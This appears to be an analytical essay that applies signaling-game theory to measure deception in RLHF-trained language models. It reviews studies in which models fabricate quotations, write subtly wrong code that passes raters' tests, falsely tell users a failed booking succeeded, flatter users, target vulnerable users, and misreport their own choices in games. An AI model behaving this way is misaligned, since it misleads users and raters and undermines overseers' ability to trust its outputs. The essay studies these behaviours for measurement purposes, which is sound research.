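# Measuring deception in language model answers trained on human preferences: a signaling-game approach

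## What is a signaling game, and how can an answer deceive without intent?

A signaling game is a mathematical model of communication between two parties, one of whom knows something the other does not. Philosophers, economists and biologists use these games to study how signals come to carry information and how they mislead. Some use them to define deception by how a signal changes the receiver's probabilities and what the sender gains from it. That definition doesn't mention intention, so it could in principle apply to a large language model, a program that generates text and whose inner workings are hard to read. The practical question is whether anyone can measure deception in this sense when the sender is a language model trained on human preferences and the receiver is a person judging its answers.

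Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, put people in roughly this position. Each rater got a passage, a question about it with two possible answers, and a model's choice between the two with an argument for that choice. The rater had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is more than most people can read in that time. One question, about open-access journals (which anyone can read free), was whether redirecting funds would improve the publications overall or bring publishers more money. The model wrongly chose the second option and supported it with what looked like quotations from the passage, full of names, percentages and sums of money. Wen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence as fabricated. The rater accepted the answer and commented, "Agree!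 statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

In ordinary English, whether the rater was deceived depends partly on what the model was trying to do, if anything. Signaling-game theory lets us ask the same question without first settling whether the model intended anything.

### The game

In his 1969 book *Convention*, the philosopher David Lewis imagined two agents, a sender and a receiver. Nature, meaning chance or whatever else settles the facts, fixes the state of the world. The sender observes this state but can only send a signal. The receiver then picks an act, having seen only the signal. The act and the state together determine a payoff for each agent.

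Lewis assumed that his two agents were rational and had shared interests. Brian Skyrms, another philosopher, dropped both assumptions. According to Godfrey-Smith (2012) in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, Skyrms showed that natural selection can produce Lewis's conventions in creatures much simpler than people. In *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, Skyrms (2008) counts both human language and signals between bacteria as signaling systems.

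*Content in Simple Signalling Systems* describes a mating game in which the state is a male's quality, either high or low. The female cannot see his quality, only whether he performs a display, which reduces a low-quality male's payoff more than a high-quality male's. Leaving that reduction aside, the payoffs are as follows. If she mates with a high-quality male, each of them gets 2. If she mates with a low-quality male, he gets 2 and she gets 0. If she refuses, both get 1.

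*Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, by Fallis and Peter J. Lewis (not David Lewis), discusses a version in which the display raises the probability that a male is of high quality from 1/4 to 1/2. For example, in a group of twelve males, all three high-quality males might display, along with three of the nine low-quality ones. A female who sees a display then has an even chance of facing a high-quality male. Her average payoff from mating is 1, the same as from refusing, so mating some of the time is as good for her as any other choice.

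When one of the three low-quality males who display does so, the female's estimate of the probability that he is low-quality falls from 3/4 to 1/2, so the signal moves her belief away from the truth. If she mates with him, he gets 2 and she gets 0, whereas each would have gotten 1 if she had refused.

The trick works only because the display is still worth the female's attention. Game theorists call an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone) *separating* if different types of sender send different signals, and *pooling* if every type sends the same one; both terms are in the glossary of *Signaling Games* (2007). A female would never be misled under full separation, while under full pooling she would learn nothing from the display and refuse everyone. The mating game falls between the two, with enough honest displays for dishonest ones to succeed. Something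 similar presumably holds for a rater who gives weight to quotations, since quotations usually support the claim they accompany.

### How a language model comes to send its signals

In this case, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shapes the language model's answers, as evolution shapes the display. RLHF has four parts.

1. Developers start with a model that can already attempt the task. This is the reference policy ("policy" is the field's word for a rule that turns inputs into outputs). Wen and colleagues made theirs for question-answering by training Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, to imitate existing answers and arguments.
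2. People judge outputs. Wen and colleagues used two sets of judgments in separate runs. One contained verdicts on answers with their arguments. The other contained votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users see two models' replies to the same prompt and pick the better one.
3. People are too slow and expensive to judge every output during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to imitate the human judgments.
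4. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the reference policy so that outputs with high reward-model scores become more likely. The result is the trained policy.

The only check on whether an answer is true comes from the people in step 2. Wen and colleagues therefore distinguish whether an answer is correct, whether a human rater approves it, and what score it gets in training. Training optimises the score directly. It raises approval to the extent that the reward model imitates raters well, and correctness only to the extent that raters can tell right from wrong. If raters approve wrong answers that come with impressive quotations, training can make such answers more common. Wen and colleagues report that their raters did accept more wrong answers after RLHF. However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that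 bugs in the training set-up may explain much of that result.

### Benefit in place of intention

On the traditional philosophical account, deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to have a false belief. But females of the firefly genus *Photuris* copy the mating signals of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Biologists want to call this deception, which is a problem for the traditional account because fireflies presumably don't have intentions about anyone's beliefs.

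Skyrms proposed a definition in his 2010 book *Signals* that covers the firefly. A signal is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. It is misinformation: it moves the probabilities of the states in the wrong direction.
2. The sender sends it systematically.
3. It benefits the sender at the expense of the receiver.

The first condition requires something weaker than a false belief. As Fallis and Lewis point out, a big bet in poker can work without convincing an opponent that the bettor has a strong hand, as long as it creates enough doubt to make him fold.

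Replacing intention with benefit takes more defending, because it can look like a change of subject. The old account required intention in order to exclude accidents. Somebody who gives a stranger wrong directions by mistake has misled him without deceiving him. Fallis and Lewis argue that requiring a benefit to the sender also excludes accidents. If a sender benefits from sending a misleading signal, then some mechanism, such as selection pressure, reinforces the sending of it, so it is no accident that the receiver is misled. *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!*, an essay on the same literature, explains that a "reward" is just whatever makes a behaviour happen more often, and nobody has to enjoy it.

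Biologists call this functional deception. *A framework for understanding post-detection deception in predator–prey interactions* counts an animal as deceptive if it benefits from passing misleading or distorted information to another animal. *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?* lists three criteria: the signal belongs to the sender's normal repertoire, the sender gives it out of context, making the receiver likely to misread it, and the receiver's typical response benefits the sender.

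Neither of these requires that the receiver lose anything. Fallis and Lewis would drop that requirement from Skyrms's definition too, because it excludes white lies and because the receiver's loss doesn't explain why the sender keeps sending the signal. The requirement matters to an experimenter because it determines whether a study has to show harm to the rater as well as gain to the model, though Skyrms himself doubted that it mattered much.

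RLHF looks like the right kind of reinforcing mechanism. *Catch me if you can*, a study of wild mice, describes the behavioural scientist Robert Mitchell's scale of deception, which runs from fixed mimicry, through automatic reactions to a stimulus and conditioned behaviour, to acts intended to deceive. A trained policy fits best at the level of conditioning, but only loosely. Mitchell's scale treats conditioned behaviour as intentional, though not intentionally deceptive, and a language model's behaviour may not be intentional at all.

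Paternotte, in his review of *Signals*, observed that Skyrms's definition leaves intention out of deception. This functional definition will not satisfy anyone who wants to know whether a model is *lying*. It can also cause confusion over the word "unintended". Wen and colleagues call the effect they report "U-Sophistry", with the U standing for "unintended", but they mean unintended by the developers, which is a separate matter from whether the model has anything like an intention of its own.

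### Two rules for "misleading"

Skyrms's first condition needs a rule for when probabilities move in the wrong direction. P(s) is the probability of state s without the signal, and P(s | m) is its probability given signal m.

Under Skyrms's rule, a message m is misleading if P(s | m) is either lower than P(s) for the true state or higher than P(s) for any false state.

Under Fallis and Lewis's replacement rule, m is misleading if and only if it makes the probabilities as a whole less accurate. Accuracy here means closeness to the distribution that gives the actual state probability 1 and every other state 0. Fallis and Lewis don't choose among the several rival measures of closeness, because the measures agree on the cases they need.

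With two states, the rules always agree, because any drop in the true state's probability raises the false state's probability by the same amount. The low-quality male's display is therefore misleading under both. With three or more states, the rules can disagree, so the choice between them matters when an experimenter uses finer categories than "right" and "wrong".

Both rules also leave open whose probabilities these are. The natural reading is that they are the receiver's credences, the probabilities she assigns to the states. Skyrms avoided that reading because he wanted his theory to cover bacteria. On his account, as Godfrey-Smith explains, a signal "changes" a probability only in the sense that the state's probability given the signal differs from its probability overall. Half of the males who display are of low quality, for example, whatever any female believes. The distinction doesn't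 matter in Fallis and Lewis's examples, since they assume a receiver who responds as well as if he knew the sender's strategy. Human raters may not respond that well. Suppose answers in a certain style are right 60% of the time, against 50% for answers in general, and a rater who sees a wrong answer in that style becomes 95% sure that it is right. That answer is misleading on both readings, but to very different degrees.

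### From the game to the rater

Fitting the open-access case to these definitions requires several decisions, including what to count as the state. *Communication and Representation* (2020) describes the state in Lewis's model as exogenous, meaning that something outside the game settles it. In this case, one of two options is right, and the passage settles which, so "the first option is right" meets that requirement. "The model's answer is right" meets it less well, because the model's choice of answer helps make the statement true or false.

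The rater's starting point is also unknown. The comment shows the rater's final conclusion, but not what the rater would have concluded after three minutes with the passage alone, or after reading the reference policy's argument, which defended the same wrong option without any quotations. Without a baseline like one of these, nobody can tell which way the probabilities moved.

Payoffs are also hard to assign. Wen and colleagues paid $3 for a correct verdict on a question and $1.50 for an incorrect one, so the mistake cost this rater $1.50. The model gained nothing when the rater accepted its answer, because its training was already over and its reward had come from a reward model built on earlier judgments.

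The table shows what each part of the game could correspond to in RLHF and marks the five choices an experimenter has to make before measuring anything.

| Part of the game | Candidates in RLHF | Decide before measuring? |
|---|---|---|
| **State** | Which of the given options is right; whether the model's answer is right; which claims in its argument are true | **Yes** |
| Sender | The trained policy | No |
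| Signal | The answer together with its argument | No, the task fixes it |
| **Receiver** | A rater with three minutes; a rater with no time limit; an ordinary user; the reward model; another model acting as judge | **Yes** |
| **Credence** | The confidence a rater reports; the probability implied by a rater's choices; the actual frequency with which such answers are right | **Yes** |
| Act | Accepting or rejecting an answer; preferring one of two answers | No, the task fixes it |
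| **Payoff** | For the model: the reward-model score, or human approval. For the rater: the bonus for a correct verdict, or the value of knowing the truth | **Yes** |
| **Baseline** | The passage and question with no answer; the reference policy's answer; full knowledge of the true state | **Yes** |

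## Did preference training make raters accept more wrong answers?

In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, preference training made raters accept more wrong answers. They ran RLHF three times, and each time raters accepted more of the trained policy's wrong answers than of the reference policy's, by 18 to 24 percentage points. Chandna and colleagues, who posted their critique in December 2025, did not rerun the human study and don't challenge its verdicts. They ask how the trained policies became so persuasive. The result matters for a great many language models if ordinary RLHF has this effect, but for far fewer if the effect needs a training set-up in which the policy has almost no chance of learning to answer correctly.

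### Two tasks and three rewards

Measuring false acceptance takes a gold label that doesn't depend on the rater. For questions about passages, Wen and colleagues used QuALITY, a dataset in which three to five people with no time limit settled the correct option. Each question originally had four options, of which Wen and colleagues kept the correct one and the most popular wrong one. For programming they used APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems. There the model writes a Python program, which counts as correct only if it passes every unit test for the problem. (A unit test runs the program on a chosen input and checks the output. APPS has 34 per problem on average.)

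For programming, the reference policy was a version of DeepSeek-Coder the same size as the Llama 2 model used for the questions. The three RLHF runs differed in their reward.

- In the *task-specific* run on QuALITY, the reward model learned from about 8,500 examples of human verdicts on an answer and its argument.
- In the *general* run, also on QuALITY, the reward model learned from about 39,000 Chatbot Arena votes.
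- The *programming* run had no reward model, because too few human verdicts on programs existed to train one. A program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest unit tests for its problem.

Wen and colleagues chose the two-test rule to imitate people. In a pilot, their raters mostly checked programs by writing simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. The rule's verdicts correlated with the raters' at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between raters. True correctness correlated with the raters' verdicts at only 0.49. The rule therefore imitates a rater fairly well, but the programming run used no actual human feedback.

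Wen and colleagues hired 45 people through the freelancing site Upwork to rate answers to the questions and kept 35 after a practice round. They hired 20 students with Python experience to rate the programs and kept 10. The practice round for questions removed very inaccurate raters, especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued, so those who remained were presumably harder to fool than the average recruit. The programming raters had ten minutes per program, compared with three per question, and could write and run tests.

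Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions from each dataset and had raters judge both policies' answers. No rater judged the same question twice, and none knew which policy had produced an answer. Raters gave their confidence that the answer was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Anything above 50% counted as acceptance, so an unsure rater counted as rejecting the answer. Some of the rise in acceptance could therefore come from raters who only moved from "unsure" to "probably right".

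### What the raters did

| | Task-specific run | General run | Programming run |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-acceptance rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Share of all verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Change in approval rate | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Change in correctness | Very small | Very small | Very small |
| Raters who made more errors after RLHF | 71% | 76% | 90% |

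Each question had two options, so a rater who guessed at random would be wrong half the time. After the task-specific run, raters who had the whole passage were wrong 58.5% of the time.

Wen and colleagues computed the false-acceptance rate only on questions that both policies got wrong. This is a good control for QuALITY. Each question had only one wrong option, so both policies must have defended the same claim, and any difference in acceptance comes from the argument. The control is looser for programming, where two wrong programs can have quite different bugs.

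The sampling plan implies that each false-acceptance rate is based on about a hundred questions. If each answer got one verdict, the difference between two rates would have a standard error of about 7 points, so rises of 18 to 24 points are unlikely to be due to chance. Wen and colleagues also checked whether a few gullible raters could have produced the result, by comparing each rater's error rate on the two policies. The average increase was statistically significant in all three runs, clearly in the two that used questions (p = 0.003 in both) but barely in the programming run (p = 0.049), which had only ten raters.

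Lack of effort doesn't explain the raters' extra mistakes either. Question raters used their full three minutes on both policies' answers. Programming raters spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, but still made more mistakes.

Raters also became more confident in their mistakes. On the questions, more of them were 100% sure that a wrong answer was right. On the programs, the increase was mainly at 75% confidence, perhaps because experienced programmers hesitate to call any program bug-free. Wen and colleagues call these results preliminary and warn against reading the confidence figures as true probabilities, since the pay scheme discouraged raters from choosing 50%.

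### Why the rates don't fit one table

Readers probably can't combine these published rates into a single confusion table, which would count the right and wrong answers that raters accepted and rejected. Such a table would give, for example, the probability that an accepted answer is right.

The general run shows the problem. According to Chandna and colleagues, correctness in the original experiment was roughly 52% before training and 50% after, so call it half throughout. The share of verdicts that were wrong should then be the average of two rates, the false-acceptance rate and the false-rejection rate (the share of right answers that raters reject):

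wrong verdicts = ½ × false acceptance + ½ × false rejection

Before training, a wrong-verdict rate of 40.8% and a false-acceptance rate of 46.7% imply a false-rejection rate of 34.9%. After training, the first two rates are 48.2% and 70.2%, which imply a false-rejection rate of 26.2%. Raters would then have approved about 56% of all answers before training and 72% after, a rise of 16 points, but the published rise is 9.4 points. In the programming run, with correctness at about 35%, the same arithmetic predicts a rise of about 9 points, which is less than the 14.3 that Wen and colleagues report.

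The likely cause is the way they drew the questions. They first sampled 200 questions that both policies got right or both got wrong, balancing the two kinds, and then 50 that only one policy got right. They reweighted the verdicts to represent the whole dataset when estimating correctness, approval and errors, but the false-acceptance rate comes only from the questions that both policies got wrong. Those questions may be unusual. For instance, the wrong option may be especially tempting, or the evidence against it may be hard to find.

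This doesn't make the false-acceptance figures wrong, but they only describe how raters behaved on one kind of question. Filling in the rest of the confusion table would require the raters' raw verdicts.

### How the wrong answers won approval

Wen and colleagues found fabricated evidence in both policies' arguments, but the reference policy's fabrications were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and raters noticed. One rater complained that some of its quotations supported the other option. The reference policy also contradicted itself, in one case defending option A at the start of its argument and option B at the end. The trained policy's arguments were more consistent, and their faulty reasoning was harder to spot.

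Real quotations could also mislead raters, so checking that a quotation was genuine wouldn't always have exposed a wrong answer. One question was whether the Belphins, characters in a science-fiction story, were robots or an alien race. They were robots, but both policies answered "an alien race" and quoted fragments of the story in support. A rater dismissed the reference policy's fragments as irrelevant, but accepted the trained policy's answer because it provided "the evidence needed".

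These examples suggest that raters accepted wrong answers more often partly because RLHF removed much of the clumsiness from the arguments without removing the errors. The clumsiness had been an accidental clue that something was wrong, so raters could end up worse off without it even if the new arguments contained no more falsehoods than the old ones.

The programs showed a similar pattern. The reference policy's wrong programs typically failed the first test that a rater wrote, whereas the trained policy's could pass all three to five of the rater's tests. One of them passed every test that the rater tried but only 26.8% of the full APPS tests, while the reference policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3%. The trained policy's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied more on testing than on reading. They also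 contained fewer of the errors that raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

The policy was rewarded for passing two easy tests, so one would expect it to get better at passing easy tests. Wen and colleagues blame the imperfect rewards in general, and note that policies they trained directly on true correctness misled raters far less often.

### What the models had to go on

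Chandna and colleagues wanted to build on this work, but became suspicious when they reran the general training run. Their trained policies gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The reference policy released by Wen and colleagues already chose B for 88.5% of questions. An answer that hardly varies gives almost no information about which option is right. Chandna and colleagues then went through the code and found two problems with the QuALITY runs.

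One was that the policy received only the first 482 tokens of each passage during training. Llama 2 can handle about 4,000, and the passages average about 5,000. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o, a much more capable model, to check whether each shortened passage still contained enough to answer its question. GPT-4o classified 88.6% of the training set and 86.4% of the validation set as insufficient. It can make mistakes, but it answered 92% to 95% of the questions correctly when given the full passage, so the estimate is unlikely to be far off.

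The other was that the reward model didn't receive the passage. It scored an answer and its argument given only the question and the two options. In the task-specific run, the reward model lacked the passage both when it was trained on human verdicts and when it scored the policy's outputs.

The policy usually can't determine which option is right, and the reward model can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Correctness stays near 50% whatever the policy does, so it can learn very little except how to raise the reward by making its arguments more persuasive. This differs from David Lewis's game, where the sender observes the state before choosing a signal, because on most training questions the policy couldn't observe which option was right.

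The programming run had a milder version of the same problem. The code cut off problem descriptions at 384 tokens, which affected roughly 30% to 35% of them, and limited the policy's programs to the same length. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limit on output could have encouraged the dense, hard-to-read code that misled raters. They would be surprised if this explained most of the programming result, but they didn't test it.

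### What happened when the critics gave the models the passage

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the general run with the full passage available to both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose to about 70%, from a starting point they give as 36% in one place and 49% in another. The reward rose too, but this time the policy was learning to answer correctly.

That is good evidence that missing information lowered correctness in the original. It is much weaker evidence about false acceptance, because no human rater judged the new policy's answers. The false-acceptance rate depends only on wrong answers, and a policy that is right 70% of the time still gives many. Those could be at least as persuasive as the original ones.

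Still, higher accuracy would matter to raters even if wrong answers stayed just as persuasive. Suppose RLHF raised correctness from 50% to 70% and false acceptance from 45% to 70%. The share of all answers that were wrong but accepted would fall from 22.5% to 21%. Raters would end up with slightly fewer false beliefs, even though the policy would be far more misleading as measured by the false-acceptance rate. Wen and colleagues' result is troubling because false acceptance rose while correctness didn't.

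The corrected run also made changes besides restoring the missing passages. Llama 2's context window was too short for a full passage, so Chandna and colleagues switched to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They had the policy write out its reasoning before answering, whereas the original policy answered first and then argued for its answer. They also rewrote the reward model's prompts to describe a system that marks each quotation as verified or unverified against the story, and to instruct the reward model not to trust unverified ones. If that system was working during training, it would have penalised the fabricated quotations that contributed so much to the original result.

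To separate these changes, Chandna and colleagues brought back the original defects while keeping the new model and prompts. Accuracy fell back to near chance, which confirms that the passage matters a great deal. But what they call reward hacking, in which the training reward rises while accuracy falls, didn't return, so the new model or the new prompts had already removed it. They didn't find out which, citing a tight computing budget, and argue that either answer would show the original result to be fragile.

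Perhaps it would, but the critics' test for reward hacking is demanding. In the original general run, accuracy fell only from about 52% to 50%. Wen and colleagues' hypothesis requires only that approval rise faster than correctness, not that accuracy fall. A policy whose accuracy stays near chance while its arguments get more convincing would pass the critics' test and still mislead raters.

The critics acknowledge most of these limits. They examined one of the three runs, call their evidence "not comprehensive", and accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They object that this experiment reveals little about how strong that incentive is in standard RLHF. Chandna and colleagues also presented this objection at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

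### The reply, and what the original paper disclosed

Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward were deliberate, because they wanted to see what RLHF does under flawed supervision, and that they neither prompted the models to deceive nor rewarded deception as such. They argued that if an exploitable reward were enough to make the resulting behaviour "intended", the same behaviour would count as intended under every reward model built on human preferences. They added that popular training software commonly shortens inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may still face the problem. They withheld the passage from the reward model to simulate a person who has no time to check a long text.

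The point about intention seems right to me as far as the developers' aims go, but it doesn't answer the complaint about realism.

A person with three minutes can search the passage for a quotation, as the 35 raters could, but a reward model without the passage can't. The human verdicts used for the task-specific reward model also came from people who, according to the original paper, worked without time constraints, which doesn't fit well with the idea of simulating a rushed judge. Chandna and colleagues point out that the judges in the earlier work that inspired the design had other help, such as a tool for verifying quotations.

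The critics also claim that Wen and colleagues mention neither the shortened inputs nor the missing information. This is only partly fair. An appendix table in Wen and colleagues' paper lists the inputs at each stage of training. For the task-specific reward model, it lists the question, the answer options, the answer and the argument, but not the passage, so a careful reader could have noticed the omission. But the table also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, although the code gave the policy a shortened one, so a reader could easily have taken the omission for an abbreviation. Wen and colleagues don't mention the shortening in the table, and in the main text they call the set-up a standard RLHF pipeline.

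The human result therefore still holds, but only as a finding about flawed training. When neither the policy nor the reward model can check the facts, RLHF can produce wrong answers that people find more convincing. We don't know how much of the 24-point rise would remain in a better set-up.

### Training on users' reactions

Developers can also train on feedback from ordinary users, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button. Evidence of misleading behaviour in this setting comes from a different study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), in which Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) on the reactions of users simulated by other language models. Micah Carroll is also one of the three critics of Wen and colleagues, so the critique doesn't come from people who dismiss the danger.

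In one of their scenarios, a user asks the model to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to react badly when told about the error, and after a few rounds of training the model was telling them the booking had succeeded. Unlike the QuALITY policy, this model had access to the state, because it had the error message.

Williams and colleagues then tried to remove the bad behaviour by having another model veto harmful conversations before they entered the training data. In the booking scenario, this filter stopped the false confirmations, but the model learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This could mislead users without any false statement, and it is harder to catch.

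They also tested a therapy-like scenario in which only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful replies, and the conversations contained hints about who those users were. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while treating the rest normally. An average over all users would barely show this, because even if false acceptance among the 2% went from zero to 100%, the overall rate would rise by only two points.

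Paid raters are harder to target in this way, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, because a model usually knows nothing about the individual who will judge its output. It can exploit only the weaknesses that raters share. The bigger limitation is that the study involved no real users. Williams and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues' experiment as evidence that real people respond similarly, so doubts about that experiment weaken their case too.

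OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an incident that involved real users. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and the company went ahead. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

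This shows that user approval can rise, or at least hold up, while a model gets worse in ways its developers care about. We can't conclude that anyone accepted more wrong answers, because OpenAI changed several things at once, described its explanation as an early assessment, and published no measurements of what users came to believe.

### Two weaker pieces of evidence

*Machine Bullshit* —

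## What counts as the state of the world when the signal is an open-ended answer?

In David Lewis's signaling game, nature fixes the state of the world, and the sender can only send a signal about it. A language model that writes a program also helps to create the state "this program is correct", because the program doesn't exist until the model writes it. An experimenter measuring whether an answer moved a rater's credences away from the truth therefore has to choose which state those credences are about, and that choice can reverse the result.

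Experiments with simple games avoid the problem. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) had 18 language models play games in which two players each choose A or B and score points from a table set by the experimenters. In the standard version, the model chooses, then writes a free-text message to the other player, who chooses last. A model that has chosen A might write, "I've decided to choose B." The state here is the model's own choice rather than something fixed by nature, but it is settled before the message, it has only two possible values, and the payoffs are known. Taylor and Bergen could therefore compare a competitive game with games in which a false message gains nothing. All 18 models misreported their choice in at least some conditions, and they were generally more likely to do so when it could benefit them.

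Those messages were open-ended text too, so the state can be defined even when the signal is free text. In the game, it was the single fact that each message was about. An answer to an ordinary question can be about dozens of facts, and no table lists the value of each one to the reader.

### The question, the output, or both

One option is to let the question alone determine the state. On QuALITY, the passage determines which of two options is right before any model sees it, and the rater's initial credence in each option doesn't depend on the model. This only works when the question has a short list of possible answers. A programming problem also determines which possible programs solve it, but nobody can hold credences about all of those programs.

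For programs, Wen and colleagues instead treated the state as a property of the output: whether the program passes all its unit tests. Any task with a gold label allows this, but the rater's starting credence then becomes a belief about the model, such as how often its programs work, so it can change whenever training changes the model. The sender can also win approval in two ways, by making the program correct or by making it look correct, whereas Lewis's sender can only choose a signal.

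The choice of state matters even with only two options, A and B. Suppose B is right. A rater starts at 50% for each option and also believes, from experience, that this model is right 70% of the time. The model picks A but argues for it badly, and the rater ends up 60% sure of A. If the state is which option is right, the rater's credence in the false state has risen from 50% to 60%, so the answer is misleading. If the state is whether the model's answer is right, credence in the false state has fallen from 70% to 60%, so the answer has brought the rater closer to the truth.

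A two-stage model explains the conflict. The policy first settles the content (here, option A) and then the presentation (the argument). Learning that the policy picked A should raise the rater's confidence in A from 50% to 70%, and the weak argument then lowers it to 60%, so the argument partly corrects the misleading effect of the choice. The two-stage model also restores Lewis's order, in which the state exists before the signal, because the content is already settled when the policy chooses the presentation.

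Code that comes with an explanation splits naturally in this way. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) covers programs that language models wrote to predict risks, together with the models' claims about what the programs estimate. In one child-welfare task, the target was the risk to a child if the agency screened the case out. One response included a claim that its code estimated this risk, but the code was also trained on screened-in cases. In the initial set of models, 131 of 1,619 responses to prompts that supplied context (8.1%) contained a misleading claim about what the code estimated, compared with 2 of 1,350 (0.15%) in a set of frontier models. In 129 of the 131, the code missed the target. In the other two, the code was right but the explanation described it wrongly. An experimenter would overlook those two if the only state were "the code is right". These figures count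 false claims and don't measure what readers came to believe.

On QuALITY, Wen and colleagues' false-acceptance rates isolate the effect of presentation, because both policies defended the same wrong option. Content and presentation are harder to separate in their programs, because tangled logic is part of the program and also part of what makes it hard to check. To separate them, one could write several versions of a single wrong program that differ in style but behave identically on every input, and compare how often raters accept each version.

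The order of the two stages is a modelling assumption. A model that reasons before it answers may choose an option because of the argument it has just written. The split still makes sense for the receiver, who sees the finished answer and can ask how much the argument adds to the choice alone.

### When there are more than two states

With three or more states, a signal can be misleading under Skyrms's rule but not under Fallis and Lewis's. It may raise the probability of a false state, which is enough under Skyrms's rule, while making the probabilities as a whole more accurate, which is the test under Fallis and Lewis's.

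Fallis and Lewis show this with a shell game. A street performer hides a ball under one of three cups, and a passer-by turns over the third cup and finds nothing. The passer-by's credences go from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). If the ball is under the first cup, the false state in which it is under the second has gained probability, so the empty cup is misleading under Skyrms's rule. Yet the passer-by has only ruled out a place where the ball isn't, and the new credences are more accurate on every measure that formal epistemologists have proposed.

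Skyrms's rule has another odd result. Suppose the first of three equally likely states is true. Under the rule, a signal that changes the credences to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) is misleading, and so is a second signal that changes them back.

The rule makes more sense as a narrower test. A signal breaks it exactly when it moves the receiver away from the truth on some yes-or-no question about the states. In the shell game, that question is whether the ball is under the second cup. It isn't, but the receiver's credence that it is rose from 1/3 to 1/2. If no false state gains probability, no group of false states can either, so the receiver hasn't moved the wrong way on any such question.

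Suppose a language model writes a program that could be fully correct, have a minor error, or have a serious error, and it actually has a minor error. Before reading the program, a rater assigns a probability of 1/3 to each possibility. After reading it, the rater assigns them 0.5, 0.4, and 0.1, respectively. The program is misleading under Skyrms's rule because it raised the rater's probability for "fully correct", which is false.

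Two standard measures of accuracy give the opposite result. The log score depends only on the credence in the true state, which has risen from 0.33 to 0.4. The Brier score adds up the squared gaps between each credence and the truth (1 for the true state, 0 for the others), so lower is better. It fell from (1/3)² + (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 0.667 to 0.5² + 0.6² + 0.1² = 0.62.

The experimenter can also merge states:

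| States | Credence in the true state | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct / minor error / serious error | 0.33 → 0.40 | Misleading under Skyrms's rule, more accurate on the log and Brier scores |
| Fully correct / any error | 0.67 → 0.50 | Misleading on every measure |
| Usable (correct or minor error) / serious error | 0.67 → 0.90 | More accurate on every measure |

Every row has the same program and the same rater credences. With three states, even the accuracy measures can conflict. If the credences had moved to (0.6, 0.35, 0.05), the log score would have improved slightly while the Brier score worsened from 0.667 to 0.785.

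The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls the underlying difficulty the partition problem. Vervet monkeys have an alarm call for leopards and sometimes give it for cheetahs. In *Propositional content in signalling systems*, Birch points out that the call fails to separate the states if leopards and cheetahs count as two states, but may separate them perfectly if both count as "large cat". He has no solution, and argues that every theory of meaning built on information theory faces this problem.

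The firefly that eats its suitors is a hard case for the same reason. Once males have adjusted their responses to the mimicry, the copied mating signal raises the probability of a mate and of a predator in the same ratio, and rules out only the state in which neither is nearby. Fallis and Lewis accepted that such a signal is no more misleading than the empty cup. They later offered a new account of what signals mean, in *Animal deception and the content of signals* (2021), on which mimicry does mislead.

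The choice of state also matters when wrong answers look exactly like right ones. A rater who knows that such answers are right 70% of the time should be 70% sure of each. If the state is whether the model's answer is right, a wrong answer leaves the rater's belief unchanged at 70%. If the state is which of two options is right, the same answer raises the rater's belief in the wrong option from 50% to 70%.

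### Long answers

A long answer can be right on some points and wrong on others, so researchers often split it into short claims and check each one. This partly restores Lewis's order, because the facts, such as the year a bridge opened, were fixed before the model mentioned them. The model chooses only which facts to mention. But twenty claims can be true or false in more than a million combinations, so in practice an experimenter would have to ask about each claim separately.

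Automatic checkers still make many mistakes. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares several on two test sets, VeriFastScore (also the name of one of the checkers) and FaStFact-Bench, which human annotators labelled. The false-support rate is the share of unsupported claims that a checker marks as supported. The extraction F1 score is high when the checker's list of claims has few missing or extra claims compared with the reference list.

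| Checker | False support, VeriFastScore | False support, FaStFact-Bench | Extraction, VeriFastScore | Extraction, FaStFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 57% | 47% | 59% | 31% |
| SAFE | 64% | 66% | 59% | 57% |
| VeriScore | 55% | 50% | 78% | 47% |
| FIRE | 64% | 48% | 59% | 32% |
| VeriFastScore | 38% | 36% | 81% | 46% |
| EAVer (Qwen3-8B version) | 42% | 36% | 81% | 74% |
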